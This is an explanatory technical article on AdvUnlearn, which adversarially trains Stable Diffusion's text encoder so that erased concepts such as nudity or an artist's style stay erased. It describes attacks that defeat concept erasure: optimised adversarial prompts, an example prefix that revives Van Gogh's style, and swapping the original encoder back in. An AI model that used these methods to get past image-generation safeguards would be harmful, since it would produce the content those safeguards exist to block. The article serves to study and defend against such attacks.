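# Adversarial training of the text encoder for robust concept erasure in diffusion models

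## How a text encoder steers an image model, and what erasing a concept means

Text-to-image diffusion models generate a picture from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by the text. Developers train them on large collections of images from the internet, so the models can reproduce content that many people don't want them to, such as nudity or the style of a working painter. Concept erasure, or unlearning, changes a model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen concept. Erased models often produce the concept again when someone optimises a prompt to bring it back. AdvUnlearn, a method from 2024, tries to prevent this by training the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the prompt, against such prompts.

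Most of the experiments on this problem use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model by current standards whose weights anyone can download.

### From prompt to picture

Given the prompt "a painting of a church", a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408) and pads the sequence to 77 positions. A lookup table then replaces each token with its token embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that is the same in every prompt. The text encoder, a 12-layer transformer, mixes information between positions, so its output vector for "church" also contains information about "painting". The encoder outputs a matrix of 77 rows and 768 columns.

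This encoder is the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion's design, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained their text encoder jointly with the rest of the model. Stable Diffusion instead kept the CLIP encoder fixed throughout training, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which CompVis, the research group behind the model, wrote for versions 1.1 to 1.4. So the denoiser, a U-Net with 860 million parameters, had to learn to use the existing outputs of the 123-million-parameter encoder.

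The model generates the image in a compressed form called the latent. An autoencoder shrinks a 512 by 512 pixel image to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each location, 48 times fewer numbers than in the image. Generation starts from a latent of random noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent and the sampling software removes some of it. After a few dozen steps, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels.

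The text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the latent, with one row for each location. The keys $K$ and values $V$ are learned projections of the text encoder's matrix, which has one row for each of the 77 positions in the prompt, and $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores every location against every position, and the softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one. The location then receives the weighted average of the values. For example, the row for "church" might get most of the weight at a location where a steeple is forming. The U-Net receives information about the prompt only through $K$ and $V$, so changing the encoder's output changes the input to every cross-attention layer without changing any U-Net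 weights.

To train the denoiser, the developers add noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a captioned image and minimise the error of the network's guess at that noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c),\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy latent at time step $t$, $c$ the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t|c)$ the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$.

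In the later stages of training, CompVis dropped the caption from 10% of the examples. The idea comes from Ho and Salimans's *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), and its purpose is to let one network predict noise both for a prompt and for an empty prompt, written $\varnothing$. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution, and the sampling software can amplify it:

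$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|\varnothing)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|\varnothing)\right]$$

The guidance scale $\alpha$ controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. The tutorial *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that a scale of 0 ignores the prompt, a scale of 1 gives the model's ordinary prediction for it, and a larger scale also pushes the image away from what the model would draw without a prompt. CompVis' example code uses 7.5.

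### Reversing the guidance

Filtering can also reduce nudity in a model's output. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter on finished images, which anyone with the code can switch off. Version 2.0 was trained from scratch on filtered data, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran both versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce harmful images) and counted the images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 such images, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

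Their own proposal, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, fine-tunes the existing model and needs no images, only a short phrase naming the concept. It starts from a wish about probabilities. If $P_{\theta_o}(x)$ is the original model's distribution over images, and $P_{\theta_o}(c_e|x)$ is how strongly that model associates an image with the concept $c_e$, the erased model should satisfy

$$P_{\theta}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta_o}(x)}{P_{\theta_o}(c_e|x)^{\eta}}$$

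so that an image becomes less likely the more it resembles the concept. Bayes' rule and the usual link between probabilities and noise predictions turn this into a training loss:

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_e)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c_e)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t|\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t|c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t|\varnothing)\right]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

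The first term, $\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c_e)$, is the prediction of the model in training when the prompt names the concept. The large round brackets contain the target, which is computed by a frozen copy of the original model with weights $\theta_o$. The target is the frozen model's prediction for an empty prompt minus the difference in square brackets, scaled by the erasing strength $\eta$. As in guidance, this difference is the concept's contribution to the prediction. At $\eta=0$, the model would learn to treat "nudity" like an empty prompt. At $\eta=1$, the usual setting, it learns to shift its prediction away from nudity by as much as the original model shifted it towards nudity.

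Guidance then magnifies the reversal. Let $d$ be the concept's original contribution, and suppose training reaches the target exactly without changing the empty-prompt prediction. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model adds $7.5d$ to the empty-prompt prediction, while the erased model subtracts $7.5d$ from it.

The training examples come from the model too. Gandikota and colleagues had the model in training partly denoise a random latent under the concept's name, ran the frozen copy twice on the result (once with the name, once without), and took a gradient step. They repeated this 1,000 times with one example per step. They trained only the U-Net and left the text encoder unchanged. For a painter's style, they tuned only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x), so that the erasure would depend on the painter's name being in the prompt. For nudity, they tuned the other layers (ESD-u),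 because many prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity. Tuning those other layers to erase Van Gogh's style also degraded the styles of other artists.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still use ESD as a baseline, the latter again with the strength at 1.0. Later methods have moved beyond the U-Net, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) treats fine-tuning CLIP as a separate category from fine-tuning the diffusion model.

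### Prompts that bring the concept back

Gandikota and colleagues overstated the robustness of their erasure when they claimed that nobody could circumvent it, even with access to the weights. The loss suggests why, since it fixes the model's behaviour for only one phrase, $c_e$. Other prompts change only as far as the edit happens to generalise to them, and 77 token positions allow a great many prompts.

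An attacker can exploit this with an adversarial prompt, which is text, or a set of vectors used in place of text, optimised until the erased model produces the erased concept. The prompt need not make sense to a reader. In one example from *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), putting "leonardnon pedro" in front of "wheatfield with crows by vincent van gogh" made an ESD model produce Van Gogh's style, which had supposedly been erased.

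The attack UnlearnDiffAtk is the standard test in this literature. The attacker takes a target image that shows the concept, adds noise to it, and searches for a few extra tokens that help the erased model predict that noise. If a prompt makes the model good at denoising a nude picture, it will probably also make the model draw one. The attack adds five tokens to the front of the original prompt for nudity, or three for styles and objects, and refines them over 40 rounds. This requires the model's weights. Assuming the attacker has them is fair for a model that anyone can download, but pessimistic for one behind a company's interface.

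Without an attack, 2% of 50 Van Gogh prompts given to the ESD model produced an image for which a style classifier's top prediction was Van Gogh. The attack raised this to 32%, and raised the corresponding rates from 14% to 60% for churches and from 4% to 54% for parachutes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), a group that included several of the same authors, worked on defense in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They measured a 73.24% success rate for the attack on a nudity-erased ESD model and designed AdvUnlearn to fix this weakness.

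Their remedy, adversarial training, comes from image classification, where researchers had found that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a classifier mistake one object for another. The defence that became standard there puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step an attacker looks for the small perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage to the current classifier, and the trainer then updates the weights to get the perturbed image right:

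$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\rho}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the classification loss and $\rho$ the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The search has to start afresh at every training step, since a perturbation that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. This makes the method slow. According to Zhang and colleagues, training with a $K$-step attack takes nearly $K$ times as much computation as ordinary training. It can also lower accuracy on unperturbed images, and some later work on classifiers tries to recover that accuracy, for example by using extra unlabelled data.

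### Three measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts for which the model, under attack, still produces the erased concept. A lower ASR is better for the defender. The count includes prompts that produce the concept even without an attack, so a high ASR can mean either that the attack defeated the erasure or that the erasure never worked well. Distinguishing the two requires also measuring the rate without the attack.

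For nudity, the prompts come from I2P, and a program called NudeNet checks the generated images for nudity. Its mistakes directly affect the ASR. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on paintings checks for styles, and an off-the-shelf network checks for everyday objects.

The test set is hard by design. In the 2024 paper, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an ASR of 100% on it, meaning that every prompt makes the original model produce nudity. A rate of 73% therefore measures how often a determined attacker with the weights and a selected list of prompts succeeds, not how likely an ordinary user is to come across a nude image.

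The other two measures concern ordinary pictures, because a model that draws only grey squares would have a perfect ASR. Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained image network converts every image into a feature vector, and the measure compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the two sets of vectors:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

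A lower FID is better. FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so a model could score well with realistic images of the wrong things. The CLIP score measures that match as the similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for the prompt, and higher is better. The 2024 paper reports both measures on 10,000 images generated from captions in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of 16.70 and a CLIP score of 0.311. The model with nudity erased by ESD was slightly worse on both, at 18.18 and 0.302.

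### How much a rate from 142 prompts can bear

These success rates are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. Zhang and colleagues reported 142 nudity prompts in their 2023 test, and most of the nudity rates in the 2024 paper fit that total. For example, 73.24% is 104 of 142, and the 21.13% reported for AdvUnlearn is 30 of 142. With 142 prompts, one more or one fewer successful prompt changes the rate by 0.7 percentage points.

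If the 142 prompts are a random draw from all the prompts of their kind, the usual 95% interval for 30 successes is

$$0.211\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.211\times0.789}{142}}=0.211\pm0.067$$

or roughly 14% to 28%. The same sum for ESD gives about 66% to 81%. The two intervals are far apart, and chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain a gap of that size. A rival method at 25% would be another matter. It would differ from AdvUnlearn by five or six prompts, too few to rank the two with any confidence.

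The interval also doesn't account for random variation between training runs or between the attacker's searches. This variation seems to matter a little, since the 2023 paper reports an ASR of 76.05% for ESD with the same attack settings, which is four more successful prompts than in 2024. Larger tests would help, but they are slow. The attack took about 26 minutes per prompt on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, or about 62 hours for all 142 prompts.

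Results for styles and objects are even less precise because those tests use 50 prompts. A rate of 2% there means one success, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to about 11%.

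## Training against a prompt that adapts: the objective, the attack search and the retain set

AdvUnlearn keeps ESD's loss, which covers only one phrase, but changes the prompt at every training step. Each step first searches for an addition to "nudity" that makes the current model generate nudity again. It then updates the weights to lower the erasure loss on the altered prompt, and the next search runs against the new weights.

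An earlier method, Receler (2023), also trained a model against prompts found by a search, and Zhang and colleagues call it the work closest to their own method, AdvUnlearn. According to *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025), a paper on backdoor attacks against concept erasure, the two methods use similar searches. Receler inserts small trainable modules into the U-Net, whereas AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder by default. They also protect ordinary images differently.

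### The attacker's target and the defender's target

Zhang and colleagues write the training problem as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{u}}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^*=\underset{\|c'-c_e\|_0\leq m}{\arg\min}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c')$$

Here $c_e$ is the phrase that names the concept, $c'$ is an altered version of it, and $m$ is the maximum number of tokens the attacker may alter. The inner problem, on the right, is to find the altered prompt $c^*$ with the lowest attack loss while the weights $\theta$ are fixed. The outer problem is to find weights with a low unlearning loss $\ell_{\text{u}}$ on that prompt. The unlearning loss is the ESD loss plus a term that protects ordinary images.

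The attack loss compares two noise predictions:

$$\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c')=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c')-\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t|c_e)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The loss compares the current erased model's prediction for the altered prompt with the frozen original model's prediction for the plain prompt "nudity". If the loss reached zero at every noise level, the erased model would respond to the altered prompt exactly as the original model responds to "nudity".

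Adversarial training for image classifiers uses a single loss, which the attacker maximises and the trainer minimises. In AdvUnlearn the attacker minimises a separate attack loss, and lowering it does not always raise the erasure loss.

The difference is easiest to see if a noise prediction is a single number. (In Stable Diffusion it is 16,384 numbers, four for each location on the 64 by 64 grid.) Let $u$ be the original model's prediction for an empty prompt and $u+d$ its prediction for "nudity", with $d$ positive. Let $p$ be the current model's prediction for the altered prompt. With the erasing strength $\eta$ at 1, the two losses are

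$$\ell_{\text{atk}}=\big(p-(u+d)\big)^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{ESD}}=\big(p-(u-d)\big)^2$$

The attacker's target $u+d$ and the defender's target $u-d$ are mirror images around the unprompted prediction $u$. Expanding the squares gives

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}=\ell_{\text{atk}}+4d\,(p-u)$$

While $p$ lies between the two targets, any change to the prompt that moves $p$ towards $u+d$ lowers the attack loss and raises the erasure loss.

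Outside the range from $u-d$ to $u+d$, maximising the erasure loss and minimising the attack loss move $p$ in opposite directions. An attacker who maximised the erasure loss would push $p$ past $u+d$, to predictions more extreme than any the original model made for nudity. If $p$ started below $u-d$, this attacker could raise the erasure loss by pushing $p$ lower, away from nudity. An attacker who minimises the attack loss moves $p$ towards $u+d$ in both cases.

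A search over 16,384 numbers has many more ways to raise the erasure loss without bringing the concept back. It could move the prediction in almost any direction, and most directions probably lead to a spoiled image rather than a nude one. Training against such prompts would prepare the model poorly for a real attack. I think this is a good reason to give the attacker a definite target, though Zhang and colleagues present the change simply as a looser form of adversarial training.

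The separate loss has a cost in the gradient. The best prompt $c^*$ depends on the weights, so the full derivative of the unlearning loss has two parts:

$$\frac{d\ell_{\text{u}}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\ell_{\text{u}}}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\ell_{\text{u}}}{\partial c^*}\,\frac{dc^*}{d\theta}$$

Changing the text encoder's weights affects the unlearning loss directly, and also indirectly by changing which prompt the attacker finds. If the attacker maximizes that same loss over a freely adjustable prompt, the indirect effect vanishes, because the loss's slope with respect to the prompt is zero at the maximum. AdvUnlearn's attacker optimizes a different loss, so that slope usually isn't zero. AdvUnlearn still alternates between improving the prompt with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the prompt fixed, so its weight updates follow only the direct effect. The paper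 doesn't measure how much this approximation matters.

### One iteration of the algorithm

Each of the 1,000 training iterations starts with a random vector as a prefix to the concept's token embeddings. The vector takes up a token position but need not match any of the 49,408 entries in the vocabulary. RamailoTech's *UnlearnDiffAttack*, the documentation for a reimplementation of the attack, gives one adversarial token as the default. With one token, the search adjusts 768 numbers.

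The position matters because information in CLIP's text encoder flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A vector before "nudity" can change the encoder's output for that word and for every position after it, but a vector after the word cannot change the output for the word itself.

The program then takes 30 steps of gradient descent on the attack loss, with a step size of 0.001. Each step backpropagates the loss through the U-Net and the text encoder to the prefix, and updates only the prefix. If every step used just the sign of the gradient, as the faster one-step version of the attack does, 30 steps could move each of the 768 numbers by at most 0.03.

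UnlearnDiffAtk, the standard test attack, uses more token positions than the training attack but must fill them with real tokens. It also optimizes the prompt so that the model predicts the noise added to a target image, whereas the training attack tries to match the original model's prediction. A model could therefore resist the training attack and still fail against UnlearnDiffAtk.

Once the search ends, the program computes the ESD loss on the prefixed prompt. It also draws five random prompts from the retain set, a list of prompts unrelated to the concept, and measures how far the current model's predictions for them differ from the original model's. It adds this difference to the ESD loss with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.3 for nudity or 0.5 for styles and objects. The Adam optimiser then updates the text encoder at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and the next iteration begins with a new random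 prefix. A full run consists of 1,000 updates and 30,000 attack steps.

The attack search is of little use until the erasure has begun to work. Before any training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so plain "nudity" already gives an attack loss of zero and a random prefix can only raise it. This may be why another reimplementation, documented in Eval-Learn's *AdvUnlearn*, has a warm-up period before adversarial training begins.

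Both reimplementations also depart from the paper by starting the search from "latest" by default, which presumably means the prefix left over from the previous iteration. That would let a search build on earlier progress, whereas a search from a fresh random prefix has to succeed within 30 steps. But fresh starts probably expose the model to more varied attacks.

Eval-Learn also defaults to 5 training iterations, to keep demonstrations quick, and warns that published results typically use 100 to 1,000. Anyone who kept the default would be testing a model that had hardly been trained. The comparison in *Erased but Not Forgotten* used 1,000 iterations.

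### Which prompt the frozen model receives

The ESD loss contains the concept phrase twice, once in the current model's prediction and once in the target computed by the frozen model. Zhang and colleagues write the loss on the attacked prompt as $\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)$. Read literally, this puts the attacked prompt in both places:

$$\text{target}=\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t|\varnothing)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t|c^*)-\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t|\varnothing)\right]$$

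On the other reading, only the current model receives the attacked prompt, and the frozen model still receives the plain prompt "nudity". It is unclear from the paper's text and pseudocode which reading is right.

The two readings agree if the original model's predictions for the prefixed prompt and for "nudity" are similar. The search doesn't ensure this, because it fits the prefix to the current weights. A prefix might bring nudity back in the erased model but weaken the word's effect in the original model. On the literal reading, the target would then be close to the empty-prompt prediction, and the update would push the model only weakly away from nudity. Keeping plain "nudity" in the target avoids this problem.

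A later paper, *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports the second reading. It writes the erasure loss with a separate symbol for the target, which is normally built from the original concept phrase. In its account, AdvUnlearn replaces the concept phrase with the attacked prompt, and nothing in the formula changes the target. This evidence is second-hand, since *AEGIS* is summarising another paper's method, but the second reading also makes better sense of the training.

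Li and colleagues argue that a fixed target is a weakness because a target built from one word leaves much of the concept in place for an attacker to find. They found that erasing "nudity" with ESD greatly changed the model's predictions for "nudity" and "naked" but had limited effect on "sexual", "erotic" and "impure".

Their alternative replaces "nudity" in the frozen target with a vector optimised so that the original model's prediction for it is close to the predictions that the original model and the model in training each make for "nudity". With this target, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 76.05% to 26.06% for ESD and from 64.79% to 5.63% for AdvUnlearn.

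The AdvUnlearn baseline here needs careful interpretation because Zhang and colleagues reported a rate of 64.79% when they applied AdvUnlearn to the U-Net, but 21.13% for their default version, which they applied to the text encoder. The comparison also leaves out image quality, which a more aggressive target could damage. Li and colleagues report that their complete method, which adds a safeguard for other concepts, matches or beats its rivals on image quality.

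### The same iteration in small numbers

The following numbers are invented, and each prediction is again a single number. They assume that the frozen model receives plain "nudity". Suppose the original model predicts 0.10 for an empty prompt and 0.50 for "nudity", so the concept's contribution is 0.40. The attacker's target is 0.50. With $\eta=1$, the defender's target is

$$0.10-(0.50-0.10)=-0.30$$

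Partway through training, the current model predicts −0.20 for plain "nudity". Its ordinary ESD loss is $(-0.20+0.30)^2=0.01$, so ordinary ESD would have almost nothing left to correct.

A random prefix changes the prediction to −0.10, which gives an attack loss of $(-0.10-0.50)^2=0.36$. After 30 steps, the search finds a prefix that raises the prediction to 0.40 and lowers the attack loss to $(0.40-0.50)^2=0.01$. With that prefix, the erased model behaves almost like the original.

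The erasure loss on the attacked prompt is now

$$\big(0.40-(-0.30)\big)^2=0.49$$

or 49 times the loss on the plain phrase. The search has turned up a failure that ordinary ESD training would have missed.

Next come the five retain prompts. Suppose the current model's predictions for them differ from the original model's by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The mean of the squares is 0.03, and the weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.009. The total loss is

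$$0.49+0.3\times0.03=0.499$$

The optimiser changes the weights slightly to reduce this total. The prediction for the prefixed prompt might fall from 0.40 to 0.38, which would lower the erasure loss to about 0.46. One update doesn't repair the failure, and the next search may find a different prefix that works just as well, so training has to reduce many such failures over 1,000 iterations.

The retain term is small in this example, but it grows with the square of the drift in the model's predictions for ordinary prompts. If that drift tripled, the weighted term would rise ninefold, to 0.081.

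If the loss is read literally, the result would also depend on how the original model responds to the prefix. If the model predicted 0.50 for the prefixed prompt, the target would still be −0.30 and the loss would not change. If the prefix lowered the prediction to 0.15, the target would be 0.05 and the erasure loss would be about 0.12.

### Adversarial training without a retain set

Zhang and colleagues first tried the simplest combination, ESD on the U-Net with an attack search at each step and nothing to protect ordinary images. They called it AT-ESD. It reduced the attack success rate for nudity from 73.24% to 43.48%. (The second figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 142, so this test may have used a slightly different set of prompts.)

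Ordinary images got much worse, with FID rising from 18.18 for plain ESD to 26.48 for AT-ESD. The paper's sample images also show the decline on prompts unrelated to nudity.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ESD loss concentrates on removing the concept and can't preserve image quality under adversarial training. The worked example points to a likely reason. In plain ESD, the loss on "nudity" and the weight updates both shrink as training succeeds. In adversarial training, the attack search keeps finding prompts with a large loss, so the weights keep changing. The loss doesn't depend on how the model draws churches or dogs, so nothing stops these changes from making those images worse.

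Their solution adapts the use of extra unlabelled data in adversarial training for image classifiers. They added prompts that the model should handle exactly as before:

$$\ell_{\text{u}}(\theta,c^*)=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}\sim\mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|\tilde{c})-\epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t|\tilde{c})\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain set and $\tilde{c}$ is a prompt from it. The method needs no photographs or labels, because the frozen model's prediction is the target. The term is zero at the start of training and grows only as the trained model's predictions move away from the frozen model's.

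On the U-Net, this restored image quality but removed most of the robustness. The FID fell to 19.88, but the attack success rate rose to 64.79%, less than nine percentage points below plain ESD's. Zhang and colleagues achieved a better balance only by moving the training to the text encoder.

### Choosing the ordinary prompts

The retain set contains 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object class]", with object classes taken from COCO or ImageNet. Each iteration uses five prompts, so each prompt appears about 20 times in a full run.

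Some object names in the retain set might lead the model to draw nudity. Such prompts would work against the erasure, because the retain term would reward the model for matching the original's prediction, nudity included. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a large language model such as GPT-4 to remove risky prompts. For nudity, they asked it to find prompts likely to produce "images with sensitive content", and gave as examples prompts that emphasise attractive clothing or specific body parts. For objects, they asked for prompts likely to produce the object or any of its synonyms.

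They tested the filter on both sources of prompts, with the same number of prompts in each set:

| Source of retain prompts | Language-model filter | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | No | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | Yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

Filtering the COCO prompts cut the number of successful attacks from 54 to 30 out of 142, with only a small loss in image quality. On ImageNet, the number fell only from 73 to 64, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues don't list the prompts that the filter removed, so it's hard to say why it helped so much more on COCO.

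The filter is also most likely to remove prompts about bodies and clothing, the same prompts whose images are most likely to degrade when a model unlearns nudity. The retain set then has no prompts that train the model to keep its old behaviour in that area. An average over 10,000 everyday captions might hardly show the damage.

In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection to retain sets. They argue that fine-tuning on a limited set of concepts may introduce new biases, and that its effect on concepts outside the set remains unclear because there are so many of them. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence against this. In their sample images, the model still drew recognisable pictures for prompts about a toilet, Picasso and a cassette player, none of which was in the retain set. But a few samples can't show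 how the model handles thousands of other subjects.

The filtered ImageNet set did slightly better than the filtered COCO set on both measures of image quality, FID and CLIP score. Both measures use COCO captions, so training on COCO objects could have inflated the COCO set's scores, but the table shows no sign of this.

### How much weight the ordinary prompts get

The weight $\gamma$ controls how strongly training protects ordinary images. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, improved from 0.282 to 0.300, but the attack success rate rose from 13.18% to 36.63%. They chose 0.3 for nudity, which gave a CLIP score of 0.290 and an attack success rate of 21.13%. Even at 0.7, the CLIP score was below the original model's 0.311.

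This trade-off affects the comparison between ImageNet and COCO. At the default weight, filtered COCO prompts gave a far lower success rate than filtered ImageNet prompts, but also a lower CLIP score. At a weight of 0.7, the COCO version had about the same CLIP score as the ImageNet version, and its success rate was 36.63%, against 45.07% for ImageNet. The difference fell from 34 prompts at the default weight to about 12, which is too few to be sure that COCO is the better source.

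The case for filtering the COCO prompts is stronger. Without the filter, the CLIP score was only 0.003 higher and the success rate was 17 percentage points worse. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced robustness by a similar amount but improved the CLIP score by 0.010. So the filter improved robustness by more than the loss of image quality would explain.

Placing the adversarial vector before the concept phrase gave an attack success rate of 21.13%. Replacing the phrase with the vector gave 36.63%, and adding the vector to the phrase's embedding gave 45.07%, though these two methods had higher CLIP scores (0.298 and 0.299).

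*EraseFlow* (2025) uses a different weight. It combines a U-Net from its own erasure method with AdvUnlearn's text encoder, then fine-tunes the encoder with weights of 1.0 on both the erasure and retain losses. Eval-Learn also defaults to 1.0. If the trend up to 0.7 continued, a weight of 1.0 would produce a noticeably weaker defence than the one in the 2024 paper. The comparison isn't exact for Eval-Learn because its default schedule alternates between erasing and retaining instead of adding the two losses.

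The reported attack success rate of 21.13% is probably also slightly too low because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the default settings. They compared weights, retain sets and ways of altering the prompt by their attack success rates, and mention no separate prompts for tuning. If they used the same 142 prompts throughout, the result partly reflects settings that suited those prompts, and the rate on new ones would probably be somewhat higher.

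## Why train the text encoder rather than the U-Net

ESD and most later methods changed the U-Net. Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder instead because it has fewer parameters and might converge sooner, because earlier research had traced visual concepts to one place in it, and because a trained encoder might work inside other image models. A more basic reason is that a prompt can affect the picture only through the encoder.

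### The only route from prompt to picture

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the noise prediction for a prompt $c$ has the form

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t|c)=U\big(x_t,\,T(c)\big)$$

where $T$ is the text encoder and $U$ is the U-Net. Some of the matrices that $U$ can receive make it draw nudity. Call the set of them $H$. Training the U-Net tries to shrink $H$. Training the encoder leaves $H$ as it is and changes $T$, with the aim that $T(c)$ falls outside $H$ for every prompt.

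If adversarial training of the text encoder succeeds, nobody can get a nude image by typing a prompt. Feeding in made-up token embeddings doesn't help, since these also go through the encoder. But the U-Net can still generate nudity as well as before, and anyone who puts the original encoder back has the original model again. OpenAI's encoder is public, and Stable Diffusion's training left it unchanged, so the public copy is identical to the original.

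An attacker can undo erasure in the text encoder by downloading the original encoder and swapping it in. This hardly matters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the original U-Net is public too. It would matter to a developer who trained a new U-Net on top of the same encoder and released only an erased version. Erasing the concept in that U-Net instead would force an attacker to search for prompts or retrain the model. Swapping encoders can also spread the protection, since the encoder that Zhang and colleagues trained lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in three related models as well.

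### A seventh of the parameters

The text encoder has 123 million parameters and the U-Net has 860 million, so the encoder takes less memory to train, because the Adam optimiser stores two extra numbers for every weight it trains. The saving in computation is smaller because AdvUnlearn's losses compare noise predictions, so the gradient must pass back through the whole U-Net to reach the encoder, both in the attack search and in the weight update.

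The text encoder's small parameter count doesn't guarantee fast training. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) timed seven erasure methods that use some kind of attack search. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder, was the slowest at 1,170 minutes. Their own method, S-GRACE, also trains the text encoder and took 4 minutes. Four methods that train the U-Net took between 40 and 90 minutes.

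S-GRACE is fast partly because its erasure loss compares the text encoder's outputs directly, so no gradient passes through the U-Net. A method that trains the U-Net can't use this shortcut. Training the encoder can therefore save time, but AdvUnlearn doesn't take advantage of this.

### Tracing a concept to a layer

The claim about where concepts are located comes from Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh". The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the token embeddings for "Van Gogh", and the image no longer follows the prompt. The third keeps the noise but replaces one layer's activations with those from the first run. If the style comes back, they call that layer causal.

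The style was judged to have come back or not by the CLIP score between the image and the original caption, with a threshold based on human ratings of ten prompts for each attribute (objects, styles, colours and actions).

In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer was causal, and only at the last token of the subject. In the U-Net, causal layers were spread widely and differed between attributes. Among style, objects, colours and actions, the U-Net's first self-attention layer mattered only for style, and a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered only for actions.

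Zhang and colleagues overstate this result when they summarise it as evidence that the causal components are concentrated in the text encoder. Basu and colleagues found causal layers in both networks, in one place in the encoder and many places in the U-Net. They also describe the prompt as a way to pull relevant knowledge out of the U-Net, which suggests that the encoder identifies what to draw while the U-Net contains most of what the model has learned about how it looks.

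A further test supports this reading. Even after noise was added to the entire text embedding, restoring certain U-Net activations could bring the image close to the original.

Having a single causal layer makes editing easy. Basu and colleagues built a method, DIFF-QUICKFIX, that changes only the output matrix $W$ of the encoder's first self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, it looks for a matrix that maps the layer's input for "Van Gogh" to its normal output for a neutral phrase:

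$$\min_{W}\ \sum_{i}\left\|Wk_i-v_i\right\|_2^2+\lambda\left\|W-W_{o}\right\|_2^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the vector for a phrase to remove, $v_i$ the output for its replacement, $W_o$ the original matrix and $\lambda$ a weight that limits the change. The problem has an exact solution, which takes under a second to compute. The matrix has 590,000 entries, about half a percent of the encoder's parameters. The edit removed styles and objects about as well as fine-tuning did, and it could remove ten at once. Editing the other self-attention layers had no useful effect.

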